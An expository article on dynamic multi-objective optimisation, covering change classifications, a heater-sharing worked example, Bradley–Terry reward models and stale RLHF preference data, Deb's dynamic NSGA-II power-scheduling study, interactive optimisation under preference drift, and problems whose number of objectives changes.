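# Changing objectives and changing environments in multi-objective optimisation, and whether AI trained on past preferences can keep up

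## What can change in a problem with several objectives

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of decisions that have to serve several conflicting goals, where past a certain point doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. In dynamic multi-objective optimisation, the goals, limits or circumstances change while somebody is still looking for a good decision. *Evolutionary Computation for Dynamic Multi-objective Optimization Problems* (Yang, 2020) introduces the subject with the examples of transport planners, who face shifting travel times, and logistics firms, whose customers' demands change. Research on these dynamic problems grew rapidly from the early 2000s, and most of it comes from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it by selection and random variation.

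Developers of AI systems have since run into a related problem. They usually cannot write down what makes a language model's answer good, so they estimate it from human judgements made at a particular time. Later, the same people may want something else, or the world may have changed while their wishes stayed the same. Whether these are really two different problems, and whether a system trained on the old judgements can cope with either, depends on exactly what has changed. Optimisation researchers have been classifying changes for more than twenty years, so their categories are a sensible place to begin.

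### Dominance, the Pareto set and the Pareto front

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamic Multi-objective Optimisation*, write the general problem like this:

minimise F(x, t) = (f₁(x, t), …, f_M(x, t))

subject to hᵢ(x, t) = 0 and gⱼ(x, t) ≥ 0

Here x is the decision, usually a list of numbers the chooser controls, and t is time. Each f is an objective function, and lower values are better. The h's and g's are constraints, which separate allowed decisions from forbidden ones. Time appears in every part of the formula. The number of decision variables may also vary, as Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Continuous Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization*. *An Unbounded Archive-based Transfer Strategy for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) deals with problems where objectives are added or removed while each function stays the same.

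With several objectives there is no single ranking of decisions from best to worst, so the field relies on dominance. Decision x dominates decision y at time t if x is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto set* contains the allowed decisions that no other allowed decision dominates, so switching from one of them to another allowed decision can improve one objective only by worsening another. The *Pareto front* contains the objective values that those decisions achieve.

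At any fixed moment, a dynamic problem is an ordinary static one, so Jiang and colleagues treat it as a sequence of static problems. The task is *tracking*, which means staying close to the best current solutions as the problem changes. The difficulty depends largely on how often the problem changes and by how much.

Someone still has to pick a point on the front. A common way is to give each objective a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts, and then minimise the weighted sum of the objectives.

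Most of what follows uses one example, in which two people, Ana and Ben, share an office with one heater. Let x be the heater's setting in degrees above 18°C, from 0 to 5, and suppose for now that the room reaches the temperature on the dial. Ana is happiest at 18°C and Ben at 20°C, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their ideal. The two objectives are then x² and (x − 2)². Above x = 2, both would be more comfortable in a cooler room. Between 0 and 2, raising the temperature makes Ben more comfortable and Ana less so, so the Pareto set is the interval [0, 2]. The Pareto front is the curve from (0, 4), at Ana's ideal temperature, to (4, 0), at Ben's. With equal weights, the average discomfort is x² − 2x + 2, or (x − 1)² + 1, so the best setting is x = 1.

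### Sorting changes by their effect

The field's standard classification, from *Dynamic Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Farina, Deb and Amato, 2004), sorts changes only by their effect on the Pareto set and the Pareto front. In Type I only the set moves, in Type II both move, in Type III only the front moves, and in Type IV neither moves, although an objective function or a constraint has changed. All four types can occur in the office.

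| What happens in the office | Pareto set | Pareto front | Type | Equal weights choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | [0, 2] | (0, 4) to (4, 0) | – | x = 1 |
| Ana and Ben both want one degree more | [1, 3] | the same | I | x = 2 |
| The landlord caps the setting at 0.5 | [0, 0.5] | (0, 4) to (0.25, 2.25) | II | x = 0.5 |
| Ben's ideal moves from 2 to 4 | [0, 4] | (0, 16) to (16, 0) | II | x = 2 |
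| Ana's discomfort doubles at every temperature | [0, 2] | (0, 4) to (8, 0) | III | x = ⅔ |
| The landlord caps the setting at 3 | [0, 2] | the same | IV | x = 1 |

The types are useful to someone who designs search algorithms. If the Pareto set has moved, the algorithm must find new decisions, but if only the front has moved, it can keep the old decisions and rescore them. Jiang and colleagues point out that even a Type IV change can matter to a search, because the route to the solutions may change even when the solutions stay the same. But the types are a poor guide to whether the final choice should change. In the Type III row, the Pareto set stays the same, yet the equal-weights answer moves from 1 to ⅔.

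Researchers have built most of their test problems around this scheme. The best-known one, FDA1, has two objectives and undergoes a pure Type I change. One variable, x₁, sets the position along the front, and all the others must equal a moving target, G(t) = sin(0.5πt), for a solution to be optimal. The front is the curve f₂ = 1 − √f₁ at every t, so the optimal decisions keep oscillating while the best achievable results stay the same.

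In practice, the type labels are less clear-cut than they seem. According to Helbig and Engelbrecht (2014), in *Benchmarks for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms*, a mistake in the 2004 definition of the next test problem, FDA2, led many researchers to classify it as Type III when it is Type II. Yang's tutorial still lists it as Type III six years later. Some later test problems switch between types as they run.

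Solving the problem again with the old objectives gives the right answer in only one of the two Type II rows. When the landlord caps the setting at 0.5, it gives 0.5, which is correct. When Ben's ideal moves to 4, it still gives x = 1, but the correct answer is now x = 2. At x = 1, the true discomforts are 1 for Ana and 9 for Ben, an average of 5. At x = 2, both are 4.

The mistake is also hard to notice. After the cap, the old setting is unavailable, so anyone who tries to use it discovers the problem immediately. After Ben's change, x = 1 still lies inside the new Pareto set, where no other setting dominates it. It is still a reasonable compromise, but equal weights now pick a different one for Ana and Ben's current preferences.

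An optimisation algorithm in the usual experiments would detect this. Jiang and colleagues report that one of the oldest and most popular ways to detect a change is to re-evaluate a few old solutions and check whether their objective values have changed. This works because the algorithm can call the current objective functions at any time. If it has only an old copy of Ben's discomfort function, the check returns the same values every time and never detects a change.

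### Sorting changes by their source

The type alone doesn't show whether a change came from the landlord or from Ben. In *Design and classification of dynamic multi-objective optimization problems*, Tantar, Tantar and Bouvry (2010) argued that the four types don't identify where changes come from, and proposed four classes based on the source instead.

In a first-order problem, the parameters change. A time-dependent transformation D alters the decision x before it reaches the objective functions, so the chooser faces F(D(x, t)). In the office, this happens if a window jams open and the room is one degree colder than the dial shows at every setting. In a second-order problem, the objective functions change, as when Ben's ideal moves. In a third-order problem, the present depends on past states. Ben might get used to warm rooms, so that last month's settings help determine his ideal this month.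 A fourth-order problem has a changing environment, by which Tantar and colleagues mean a set of parameters around the functions. The landlord's cap is part of this environment.

The classes overlap, so they do not fully supply what the four types lacked. In the jammed-window example, the room is always one degree colder than the dial setting x, so Ana's discomfort is (x − 1)² and Ben's is (x − 3)². The formulas would be the same if the window were fine and both of them wanted the room one degree warmer, so the algebra cannot distinguish the two cases. In both, the Pareto set moves to [1, 3] and the front stays the same.

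Tantar and colleagues concede that one could arguably model a first-order problem as a second-order one, and that different sources can shift the Pareto set by exactly the same amount. They answer that the source is a fact about the real problem, not the modeller's choice, so putting a problem in a class is "subject to semantic considerations", meaning that one has to know what the symbols stand for. This seems right, and it matters in practice because someone should measure the room if the window is the cause, but ask Ana and Ben if they are.

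Jiang and colleagues observe that when several sources act at once, the classification does not show how much each one matters. They add that researchers have tried both schemes mainly on artificial problems, so it remains unclear how well either sorts real ones.

### Two meanings of "environment"

In the technical literature, "environment" often just means the problem as it stands at the moment. Jiang and colleagues define the severity of a change as the size of an "environmental change", which for them includes changes to the objective functions. Helbig and Engelbrecht describe Type IV as a change in the environment that leaves the set and front unchanged. *Transfer Learning based Dynamic Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (2016) introduces t as "the time or environment variable". For Shao and colleagues, new coefficients inside the objective function make a new environment. Even Tantar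 and colleagues, who have a separate class for the environment, include weights in it along with constraints, although a weight measures how much somebody cares about something. Under this usage, Ben's change of taste is an environmental change, so the question of whether goals or circumstances have changed cannot arise.

From here on, "drift" has a narrower meaning. *Environment drift* is a change over time in constraints, circumstances or the effects of actions, while the value of each outcome stays the same. The landlord's cap is an example. *Objective-function drift* is a change over time in what is being optimised, so that the same outcome has a different value, as with Ben's new ideal. *Preference drift*, a change over time in what a person or group prefers, often causes objective-function drift. It may change an objective, the weights, or which objectives count.

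The test is to define the outcome, hold it fixed, and ask whether anyone now values it differently. In the office, the outcome is the room temperature. The jammed window doesn't change how anyone feels about 19°C, so it is environment drift. A system that stores discomfort as a function of room temperature, and learns that the room is now colder than the dial setting, will find the right setting without asking anyone. A system that stores discomfort as a function of the dial setting will get it wrong, and its error will look just like the result of a change in taste. Keeping the old objectives and solving again is therefore a safe response to environment drift only when the objectives refer to outcomes and the solver has accurate information about the new circumstances.

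Researchers have been slow to account for changing preferences. According to Jiang and colleagues, a review by Wierzbicki from the late twentieth century concluded that preference changes during the decision process have significant implications for multi-objective optimisation. In 2004, Farina, Deb and Amato expressly set aside the case of a decision maker whose preferences change. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024) states that much of the literature still fails to account for such changes.

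### When the objective comes from human comparisons

So far, somebody has always known the formula for Ben's discomfort, but nobody knows the equivalent formula for a language model's responses. Developers instead estimate a *reward function*, which gives each response a score (higher is better, unlike with discomfort, so the signs flip). They estimate it from comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each one consistently.

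The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. For a prompt q and two responses a and b,

P(a preferred to b, given q) = σ(r(q, a) − r(q, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To fit the model, a developer collects many triples of prompt q, preferred response and rejected response, and searches for the function r that minimises the sum of −log σ(r(q, preferred) − r(q, rejected)). Each triple adds a large penalty if the rejected response has the higher score and a small one if the preferred response scores much higher. Only differences between scores matter, so adding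 the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this function to train a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next they gather human comparisons and fit the reward function, which is typically itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Then they have the first model produce responses, score these with the reward function, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages in training a commercial model, alongside methods that reward answers a computer can check. Much of a model's style and manner still comes from RLHF.

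In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data and do not assume that true hidden scores exist. They prove that fitting brings the model as close as its form allows to the dataset's preference distribution, which gives the probability, for each pair of responses, that one beats the other in that collection of triples. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent those probabilities, the best fit reproduces them exactly.

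A triple contains a prompt and two responses, but no date. Suppose Ben compares x = 1 with x = 3. While his ideal is 2, he is indifferent and picks each half the time. Once his ideal is 4, his discomfort is 9 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 3. If his score is minus his discomfort, the formula gives a probability of more than 99.9% that he chooses 3. In a dataset with equal numbers of old and new comparisons, he chooses 3 about 75% of the time, which matches neither his old preferences nor his new ones.

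A second loss occurs when the data come from more than one person or reflect more than one goal. Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". In the office example, if Ana and Ben choose jointly and with equal weight, their joint score is −(x − 1)² − 1. Fitting drops the constant and leaves −(x − 1)², which is the reward function of one person who would like 19°C. The fitted function no longer shows that the choices came from two people with different preferences.

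Suppose a later round of comparisons yields −(x − 2)². Ben's ideal may have moved to 4, both may want one degree more, or Ben may have taken over the thermostat, so that his old wish for 20°C carries all the weight. All three changes give the same function, so new comparisons would show that the joint preference has moved but not whose wishes had changed.

The fitted function handles the landlord's cap as well as the original objectives did. Maximising −(x − 1)² subject to x ≤ 0.5 gives x = 0.5. The fitted function can't account for Ben's new ideal, however. A problem like the jammed window is worse for a language model than for a heater, because the model's reward function scores a prompt and a response, which are more like a dial setting than a room temperature. If a clinic closes, an answer that sends people there becomes a bad one, even though nobody's wishes have changed. The reward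 function still gives that answer its old score unless the prompt reveals the closure. This is strictly environment drift, but it still leaves the reward function out of date.

A *preference snapshot* is a set of human judgements that developers collect over a limited period and then use as if it were permanently valid. Lambert reports that a typical contract with a data supplier might run for six weeks, with a batch each week, and that teams hope for the most useful data near the end. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only a past dataset, from online RLHF, in which developers can collect more comparisons as they go. Online collection postpones the snapshot, but the last version of the reward function is still fixed once collection ends. Even during collection, old and new triples count equally unless someone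 decides to weight them differently.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of how quickly a record of people's preferences goes out of date. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and analysed the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which were repeated every time. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time. They changed their answers least when nearly all the considerations favoured one patient, and more when the considerations conflicted, which is the situation multi-objective optimisation deals with. For participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, models trained on their earlier choices made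 more errors over time.

Two weeks is very little time for anyone's moral outlook to change, and Keswani and colleagues do not claim that every participant's did. Some participants seem to have settled on a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients. Others' answers varied more or less at random, perhaps because of their attention or the time of day. A developer would want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore a change caused by tiredness, but both appear in a list of choices as a different answer to the same question.

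## A power schedule when electricity demand changes

The landlord's cap changed which temperatures Ana and Ben could have, but not how they felt about any of them. Electricity companies deal with this kind of change all day, as demand for power rises and falls while the reasons for preferring one way of generating it over another stay the same. In *Dynamic multi-objective optimization and decision-making using modified NSGA-II*, Deb, Udaya Bhaskara Rao and Karthik (2007) used a power company's scheduling problem to find out how often demand could change before a search algorithm could no longer track the best schedules. Deb (2013) gives the method and the figures in *Two Approaches for Single and Multi-Objective Dynamic Optimization*.

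### Fuel, emissions and demand

The model has two hydroelectric units, which run on stored water, and four thermal units, which burn fuel. The decision is how many megawatts (MW) each unit should produce in each period of a 48-hour schedule. The company wants to minimise two things, the total cost of fuel and the total emissions of nitrogen oxides, and only the thermal units add to either. For a thermal unit producing P megawatts, the hourly amounts are

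cost = a + bP + cP² + |d sin(e(P_min − P))|

emissions = α + βP + γP² + η exp(δP)

P_min is the unit's lowest allowed output, and the other letters are constants that differ between units. The sine term adds ripples to the cost curve, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in a small dip.

Demand appears in neither formula. It enters through a constraint that must hold in every period:

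thermal output + hydro output − demand − transmission losses = 0

The losses depend on the outputs, so a random schedule will almost never balance. Deb uses the equation to repair it. Each unit also has a minimum and a maximum output, and each hydro unit must use exactly its allotted water over the 48 hours.

When demand changes, the Pareto set and the Pareto front both move. Running the units at yesterday's outputs would cost and pollute as much as it did yesterday, but the total output would no longer match demand. This is environment drift, as defined earlier.

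In the study, demand starts at 1,300 MW and moves in straight lines to 900 MW at hour 12, 1,100 MW at hour 24, 1,000 MW at hour 36 and back to 1,300 MW at hour 48. Deb treats demand as constant for a short period, solves that smaller problem, and moves on to the next period. To optimise the whole schedule at once, the company would have to know the demand curve in advance and, with half-hour periods, choose 576 numbers together.

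The water limit could spoil this approach, because water used now is not available later. In the hourly schedule that Deb describes, the hydro units therefore run at a constant 219.76 and 398.11 MW. The thermal units supply the rest, about 282 MW plus losses when demand is lowest and 682 MW plus losses at the peak. Each period is then a separate problem, but the company can no longer save water for the peak.

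### How NSGA-II chooses which schedules to keep

The search algorithm is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, which Deb helped to develop. It starts with a population of N random solutions. In each generation it makes N new ones by combining and randomly altering the old ones, then keeps N of the combined 2N.

The algorithm first ranks the solutions in the pool by dominance to decide which to keep. The first rank consists of the solutions that no other solution in the pool dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, finds the solutions that no other remaining solution dominates, and continues until every solution has a rank. It then fills the new population one rank at a time.

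Usually the last rank to be admitted has too many members for the places left. The algorithm then picks the solutions with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how isolated each one is, so that the selected solutions cover the whole range of compromises. To calculate a solution's crowding distance, the algorithm takes the gap between its neighbours on either side for each objective, divides it by the full range of that objective, and adds the results. The solutions at the two ends are given an infinite crowding distance, so they are selected first.

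Deb (2007), in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (EMO)*, illustrates the algorithm's predecessor with the functions x² and (x − 2)², which are also Ana's and Ben's discomforts. Suppose the pool contains the heater settings 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the algorithm can keep three. The first four settings form the first rank, which is one too many. The algorithm keeps the two ends, 0 and 2. The crowding distance of 0.5 is 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, and that of 1 is 3.75/4 + 2.25/4 = 1.5, so the algorithm drops 0.5 and keeps 1.

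### Adapting the algorithm to change

Ordinary NSGA-II assumes that the problem does not change. If demand changed, an old schedule would keep its score from the old demand and could displace new schedules that balance supply with the new demand. Deb and colleagues therefore added two steps.

The first is the re-evaluation check described earlier, which the algorithm applies in every generation to a random 10% of the old solutions. If any objective or constraint value has changed substantially, it re-evaluates all the old solutions before comparing them with the new ones. Here the check detects the change through the constraint, because the old outputs no longer add up to demand, although their cost and emission values are the same as before.

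The second step adds variety. By the time demand changes, the population has gathered around the old Pareto set, and combining similar schedules mostly produces similar ones. The algorithm therefore replaces part of the population, either with random schedules (DNSGA-II-A) or with strongly mutated copies of existing ones (DNSGA-II-B). Jiang and colleagues put the usual share at about 20%. They consider random schedules better for severe changes and mutated ones better for subtle changes, since a mutated copy stays related to a schedule that was good before.

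### How often demand could change

Deb scores each front by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a reference point that is bad on both. He divides this by the hypervolume of a near-ideal front, which he gets by running ordinary NSGA-II for 500 generations on each period's problem with demand held constant. A ratio of 1 means the two fronts cover the same area. He counts tracking as acceptable if at least 95% of the fronts in a run reach a ratio of 0.9.

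Every run had 960 generations, so more frequent changes left fewer generations between them. The table gives the results for random replacement and the largest step in demand that the curve implies.

| Time between changes | Periods in 48 hours | Generations per period | Largest step in demand | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 16 | 60 | 100 MW | acceptable |
| 1 hour | 48 | 20 | 33 MW | acceptable |
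| 30 minutes | 96 | 10 | 17 MW | acceptable |
| 15 minutes | 192 | 5 | 8 MW | not acceptable |

Shorter periods follow the true demand curve more closely, but tracking failed at the shortest period. Although the steps in demand were smallest there, five generations were too few to find even a slightly different front. In an overview chapter, Deb turns this trade-off into a general procedure that shortens the period if the fronts are good enough, lengthens it if they aren't, and stops at the shortest period that works.

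With half-hour periods, the algorithm worked when random schedules replaced about 20% to 70% of the population. Replacing fewer added too little variety, and replacing more discarded too many useful schedules. This wide range suggests the result doesn't depend on careful tuning. Deb's 2007 tutorial also lists half-hour changes as satisfactory, with either random or mutated solutions.

The half-hour limit, however, depends on the three minutes allowed for each generation (960 generations over 48 hours). The more useful finding is that the algorithm needed between five and ten generations per change, which a faster computer could complete in much less time. The experiment also let the computation fill the whole period, so in practice the schedule for a given half-hour would be ready only as that half-hour ended, unless the company started early from a forecast. Deb would prefer the computation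 to take about a quarter of the period, which for ten generations in half an hour means 45 seconds each.

The evidence is also fairly thin, because Deb made only one run for each setting and used the same smooth demand curve throughout. If a large factory shut down, demand could fall by far more than 17 MW at once, and ten generations might not be enough.

### Detection, memory and prediction

Re-evaluating a few solutions works well here because demand enters the power balance of every schedule, so re-evaluating even one would reveal a change. In other problems, a change may affect only some regions, and the check will miss it if none of the chosen solutions lies there. Jiang and colleagues describe two alternatives. One places the test solutions deliberately, for example at equal distances across the decision space. The other compares whole populations with a statistical test, which helps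 when the objective values are noisy. None of these methods catches every change, yet almost all studies assume that changes are detectable. An algorithm can avoid this assumption by re-evaluating every solution in every generation, but that takes a lot of computation.

When the algorithm detects a change in demand, random replacement makes no use of any pattern in the changes. Memory methods store good solutions and bring them back later, on the assumption that old conditions will return. On Deb's curve, demand is 1,000 MW at hours 9, 18 and 36. If hydro output stays constant, the scheduling problem for the thermal units is the same each time, so a front saved at hour 9 would still be correct at hours 18 and 36. Memory would be much less useful if demand kept reaching new highs.

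Prediction methods instead estimate where the Pareto set will move next and place new solutions there. The simplest assume that it will repeat its last move. This works well where the demand curve is straight, but at a turning point it can be worse than making no prediction. With half-hour periods, demand falls from about 917 MW to 900 MW just before hour 12. Repeating that step predicts 883 MW, but demand rises to 908 MW. The prediction is wrong by 25 MW, whereas keeping the last value would have been wrong by 8 MW. More elaborate predictors use machine learning models and can follow curved paths, but they still work only if past movements help predict the next one.

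Few real problems always fit one assumption, so some researchers combine the methods. *A dynamic multi-objective evolutionary algorithm using a change severity-based adaptive population management* describes a version of NSGA-II that estimates how severe a change is and sets the numbers of remembered and random solutions accordingly. Work on memory also continues. The method in the 2026 paper mentioned earlier transfers solutions from an archive with no size limit.

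### What the company already knows

All these methods require the algorithm to score a schedule correctly under the new conditions. This is possible here because the power company measures demand and can put the new figure directly into the balance equation. The algorithm hardly needs to detect the change, since the company could flag it.

The cost and emission formulas also stay valid throughout the 48 hours, which is a reasonable assumption for two days but wouldn't be for two years. If the price of fuel rose, the constants in the cost formula would be wrong. This would still be environment drift, because the company would still want to spend less, but the re-evaluation check would miss it, as it would with an old copy of Ben's discomfort function. The algorithm would keep tracking the wrong front until somebody entered the new price.

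### Choosing one schedule from each front

Even a perfectly tracked front leaves the company with many schedules, and it can run only one. Deb points out that choosing one normally takes time, and sometimes group discussions, which is impractical every half-hour. The company therefore needs a rule for choosing that it can set in advance.

Deb's rule gives each schedule x on the front a pseudo-weight for cost:

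w₁(x) = A / (A + B)

A = (highest cost on the front − cost of x) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

B is the same fraction for emissions. A is the share of the possible cost saving that x achieves, and B is its share of the possible emissions cut. If cost and emissions matter equally, the rule picks the schedule with w₁ closest to 0.5, where the two shares are about equal. The 0.5 stays fixed for the 48 hours.

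With hourly changes, this compromise produced a total cost of 74,239 and total emissions of 25,314, in the model's units. Considering only cost produced 69,355 and 27,689, and considering only emissions produced 87,197 and 23,916. The compromise costs 7% more than the cheapest plan and emits about 9% less. Moving from the compromise to the cleanest plan would cut emissions by less than 6% and raise costs by 17%.

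In 2013 Deb still saw automatic choice as largely a matter for future research. *Integrating machine learning with dynamic multi-objective optimization for real-time decision-making* (Sarkar, Khanapuri and Tiwari, 2025) combines machine learning with NSGA-II to make decisions in real time as objectives and constraints change.

Even if a rule of this kind stays the same, the extra cost the company accepts to avoid a given amount of pollution can change. Deb notes that choosing the middle of the front differs from minimising an equally weighted sum, and the difference matters when the front moves. In the office example, both methods give x = 1 at first. After the landlord caps the setting at 0.5, equal weights give 0.5, but the pseudo-weight rule gives about 0.3. The cap has shrunk the range of Ana's possible discomfort much more than Ben's, so the rule now gives each unit of her discomfort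 more weight, although neither of them feels differently about any setting. In the same way, the power company's rule can put a different implicit price on emissions at 3 a.m. than at the evening peak. If the company wants a kilogram of nitrogen oxides to count equally at all hours, it should set a price per kilogram and choose the schedule with the lowest combined cost.

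## A decision maker who changes her mind during the search

The power company could fix its compromise between cost and emissions before the search began. Many people can't do this, because they find out what they want partly by seeing what is available. Interactive optimisation suits them better. It periodically pauses the search, shows a person (the *decision maker*) a few solutions, and uses her judgements to guide the rest of the search. If she changes her mind between two pauses, some of her earlier judgements no longer describe what she wants.

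*Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, by Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, simulates a decision maker who changes her mind during the search and compares three ways of treating her earlier judgements.

### Learning a utility function from rankings

The search starts with 200 generations of ordinary NSGA-II, the algorithm from the power schedule. The decision maker then ranks five solutions. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, uses her ranking to estimate a *utility function*, which predicts how much she would like a solution from its objective values. For the next 30 generations, this prediction replaces the crowding distance, so the algorithm favours solutions she would probably like over isolated ones. She ranks five solutions nine times in all, and the search ends after 500 generations.

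The decision maker in the experiment is also a program. It ranks solutions by a true utility function that is hidden from the search. One version of the function uses only the worst weighted objective value, while the other adds up the squares of the weighted values.

Each test problem has 4, 10 or 20 potential objectives, but at the start the decision maker cares about only two. The rest are *irrelevant*, meaning that changing their values would never change her ranking. The objectives the algorithm is currently optimising are *active*, and a *hidden* objective is relevant but not active. If she cares about objectives 1 and 2 while the algorithm optimises 2 and 4, objective 1 is hidden and the work on objective 4 is wasted.

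A hidden objective can do more harm than an irrelevant one. Suppose a manager choosing an office heater setting, x, cares equally about Ana and Ben, but the algorithm minimises only Ana's discomfort, x². The setting x = 0 then dominates every other setting, so the search discards x = 1, the setting the manager wants.

After each ranking, the algorithm tests which potential objectives help to explain it, activates those and can drop the others. The test can find a hidden objective only if somebody has already listed it as a potential objective. It can also mistake a relevant objective for an irrelevant one when all five solutions have the same value on it, since a constant can't explain a ranking. An objective that the search has already fully optimised may therefore seem irrelevant. Shavarani and colleagues added 1% noise to such constant values, which clearly helped on two of their four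 types of problem.

### One change of mind

The decision maker changes her mind once, at the third of the nine interactions. To simulate this, the program pairs each relevant objective with an irrelevant one and mixes their values before she ranks the solutions:

new f₁ = (1 − γ)f₁ + γf₂

new f₂ = (1 − γ)f₂ + γf₁

f₁ is the relevant objective, f₂ is the irrelevant one, and γ sets the size of the change. The objectives keep their roles at γ = 0 and swap them at γ = 1. Since f₂ started with a weight of zero, only the first line affects her ranking. If the office manager first considers only Ana and then changes her mind by γ, she minimises (1 − γ)x² + γ(x − 2)², and her preferred setting moves from 0 to 2γ. The discomfort functions stay the same, so this is preference drift that changes which objectives count and how much.

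The algorithm doesn't know when the change happens or how large it is. Shavarani and colleagues gave it three options for the old rankings:

- keep them all and add the new ones
- keep only the latest ranking
- keep them all until the latest ranking points to a relevant objective that is not active, then discard everything older

With the last option, the algorithm does not detect when the decision maker only changes the weights of objectives that are already active, so it keeps the outdated rankings.

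### Which rankings to keep

Keeping only the latest ranking gave the worst results at every value of γ. This is unsurprising, because a ranking of five solutions contains only ten pairwise comparisons, which is very little data for learning a preference over as many as 20 objectives.

The other two options, keeping everything and discarding on detection, were closer in performance. During the interactions, keeping everything appears to have done much better at γ = 0, where the decision maker never changes her mind. Its advantage shrank as γ rose and was small from γ = 0.5 upwards. At γ = 0.75, discarding on detection did better in the early interactions. However, discarding on detection produced better final solutions at every value of γ. Shavarani and colleagues present these comparisons as graphs, without a table of values for each γ.

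False alarms probably explain why discarding did badly at γ = 0. Five solutions have 120 possible orders, so an objective unconnected to the decision maker's ranking will match it exactly, or exactly in reverse, one time in 60. With 18 independent irrelevant objectives, at least one will do so about 26% of the time. A test that accepts weaker matches will produce more false alarms, each of which can erase good data.

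Discarding also produced the better final solutions at γ = 0, when no ranking was out of date, so some of its advantage must come from something other than removing old preferences. One possibility is that relearning the utility function makes the search explore more widely.

The timing of the change also favours keeping everything. If the third ranking already reflects the new preferences, only 10 of the 45 judgements collected by the end are outdated. If the change had come at the eighth interaction, 35 would have been outdated, and keeping everything might have done much worse.

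The published tables, which do not separate the values of γ, show that recovery can be slow. On the DTLZ7 problem, whose best solutions lie in separate regions, average utility (higher is better) fell from 0.977 at the third interaction to 0.878 at the fourth when the number of active objectives was fixed. By the ninth, it had recovered only to 0.907. When the algorithm instead started with every objective active and dropped those that seemed irrelevant, utility was lower at first but ended at 0.948. A search that has concentrated on one region has few solutions elsewhere when the decision maker's preferences change. Taylor and colleagues had earlier dealt with this by keeping an archive of past solutions and bringing back those closest to the new preferences.

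A real decision maker would be harder to track than the simulated one, who never contradicts herself. People in the kidney study sometimes reversed their answers, and an algorithm that discards old data whenever answers change could discard it constantly. Shavarani and colleagues suggest keeping the old rankings that agree with the new ones. Campigotto had earlier handled drift in a related algorithm partly by giving old examples less weight, an idea also used in language-model training.

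### Choosing again from a stored set

One could find and store the whole Pareto set first, then let the decision maker choose from it again whenever she changes her mind, instead of relearning her preferences during the search. Whether this works depends on what has changed.

Suppose she only changes the weights. With weight w on Ben's discomfort and 1 − w on Ana's, the best heater setting is x = 2w. For example, a weight of 0.75 on Ben's discomfort gives x = 1.5. As w goes from 0 to 1, the best setting goes from 0 to 2, so the stored set [0, 2] contains the answer for any weights and nobody has to search again.

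If Ben's ideal also moves from 2 to 4, the best setting becomes 4w. With w = 0.75 this is x = 3, which is outside the stored set. The weighted discomfort is 3 at that setting and 5.25 at the old answer of 1.5. The best stored setting, x = 2, gives 4, but the system can pick it only if it knows Ben's new discomfort function. With the old function and a weight of 0.75, it would still choose 1.5.

Suppose instead that Ben's ideal stays at 2 and a third colleague, Carla, joins the office. She is happiest at 23°C, or x = 5, so the Pareto set grows to [0, 5]. Every stored setting is still a reasonable compromise, but the settings between 2 and 5 are missing, including 2.33, the best one when all three people have equal weight. A new objective doesn't always enlarge the set. If the new objective were the heating bill, which is lowest at x = 0, the Pareto set would still be [0, 2].

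### When objectives come and go

Chen, Li and Yao (2016), in *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives*, gave the first full treatment of adding and removing objectives. They had found only one earlier study that discussed the effects of such changes. In one of their examples, a computer needs to save energy only when it is unplugged. In another, a project's deadline becomes so tight that salary costs no longer matter.

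Their first theorem is that the old Pareto set is a subset of the new one when an objective is added, and contains the new one when an objective is removed. A decision that beats a rival on an old objective still beats it there after the addition, so the rival cannot dominate it. Ties are an exception. Suppose the office has two heaters that produce the same temperatures, but one uses more electricity. Ana and Ben don't care which one is on, so the Pareto set includes settings of both. Once electricity use becomes an objective, the wasteful heater's settings drop out of the set.

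Apart from such ties, stored solutions remain non-dominated when an objective is added, but they cover too little of the new Pareto set. Chen and colleagues showed this by running an ordinary algorithm on a problem with two objectives and then adding a third. The old solutions were still close to the Pareto front, but they lay along a curve, while the new front was a surface. Methods that predict where the Pareto set will move help little here, because the set has expanded rather than moved. When an objective is removed, some solutions are no longer on the front, and many of the rest are near-duplicates.

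Their algorithm therefore keeps two populations. One holds the best solutions found so far, and the other supplies variety. When an objective is added, the algorithm refills the second population with random solutions spread evenly over the decision space. Ruan, Minku and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer for Dynamic Multi-objective Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives*, found that these random solutions did not provide enough variety on harder problems. Their own method expands or contracts the old Pareto set, and it did better on 13 test problems, especially when changes came quickly.

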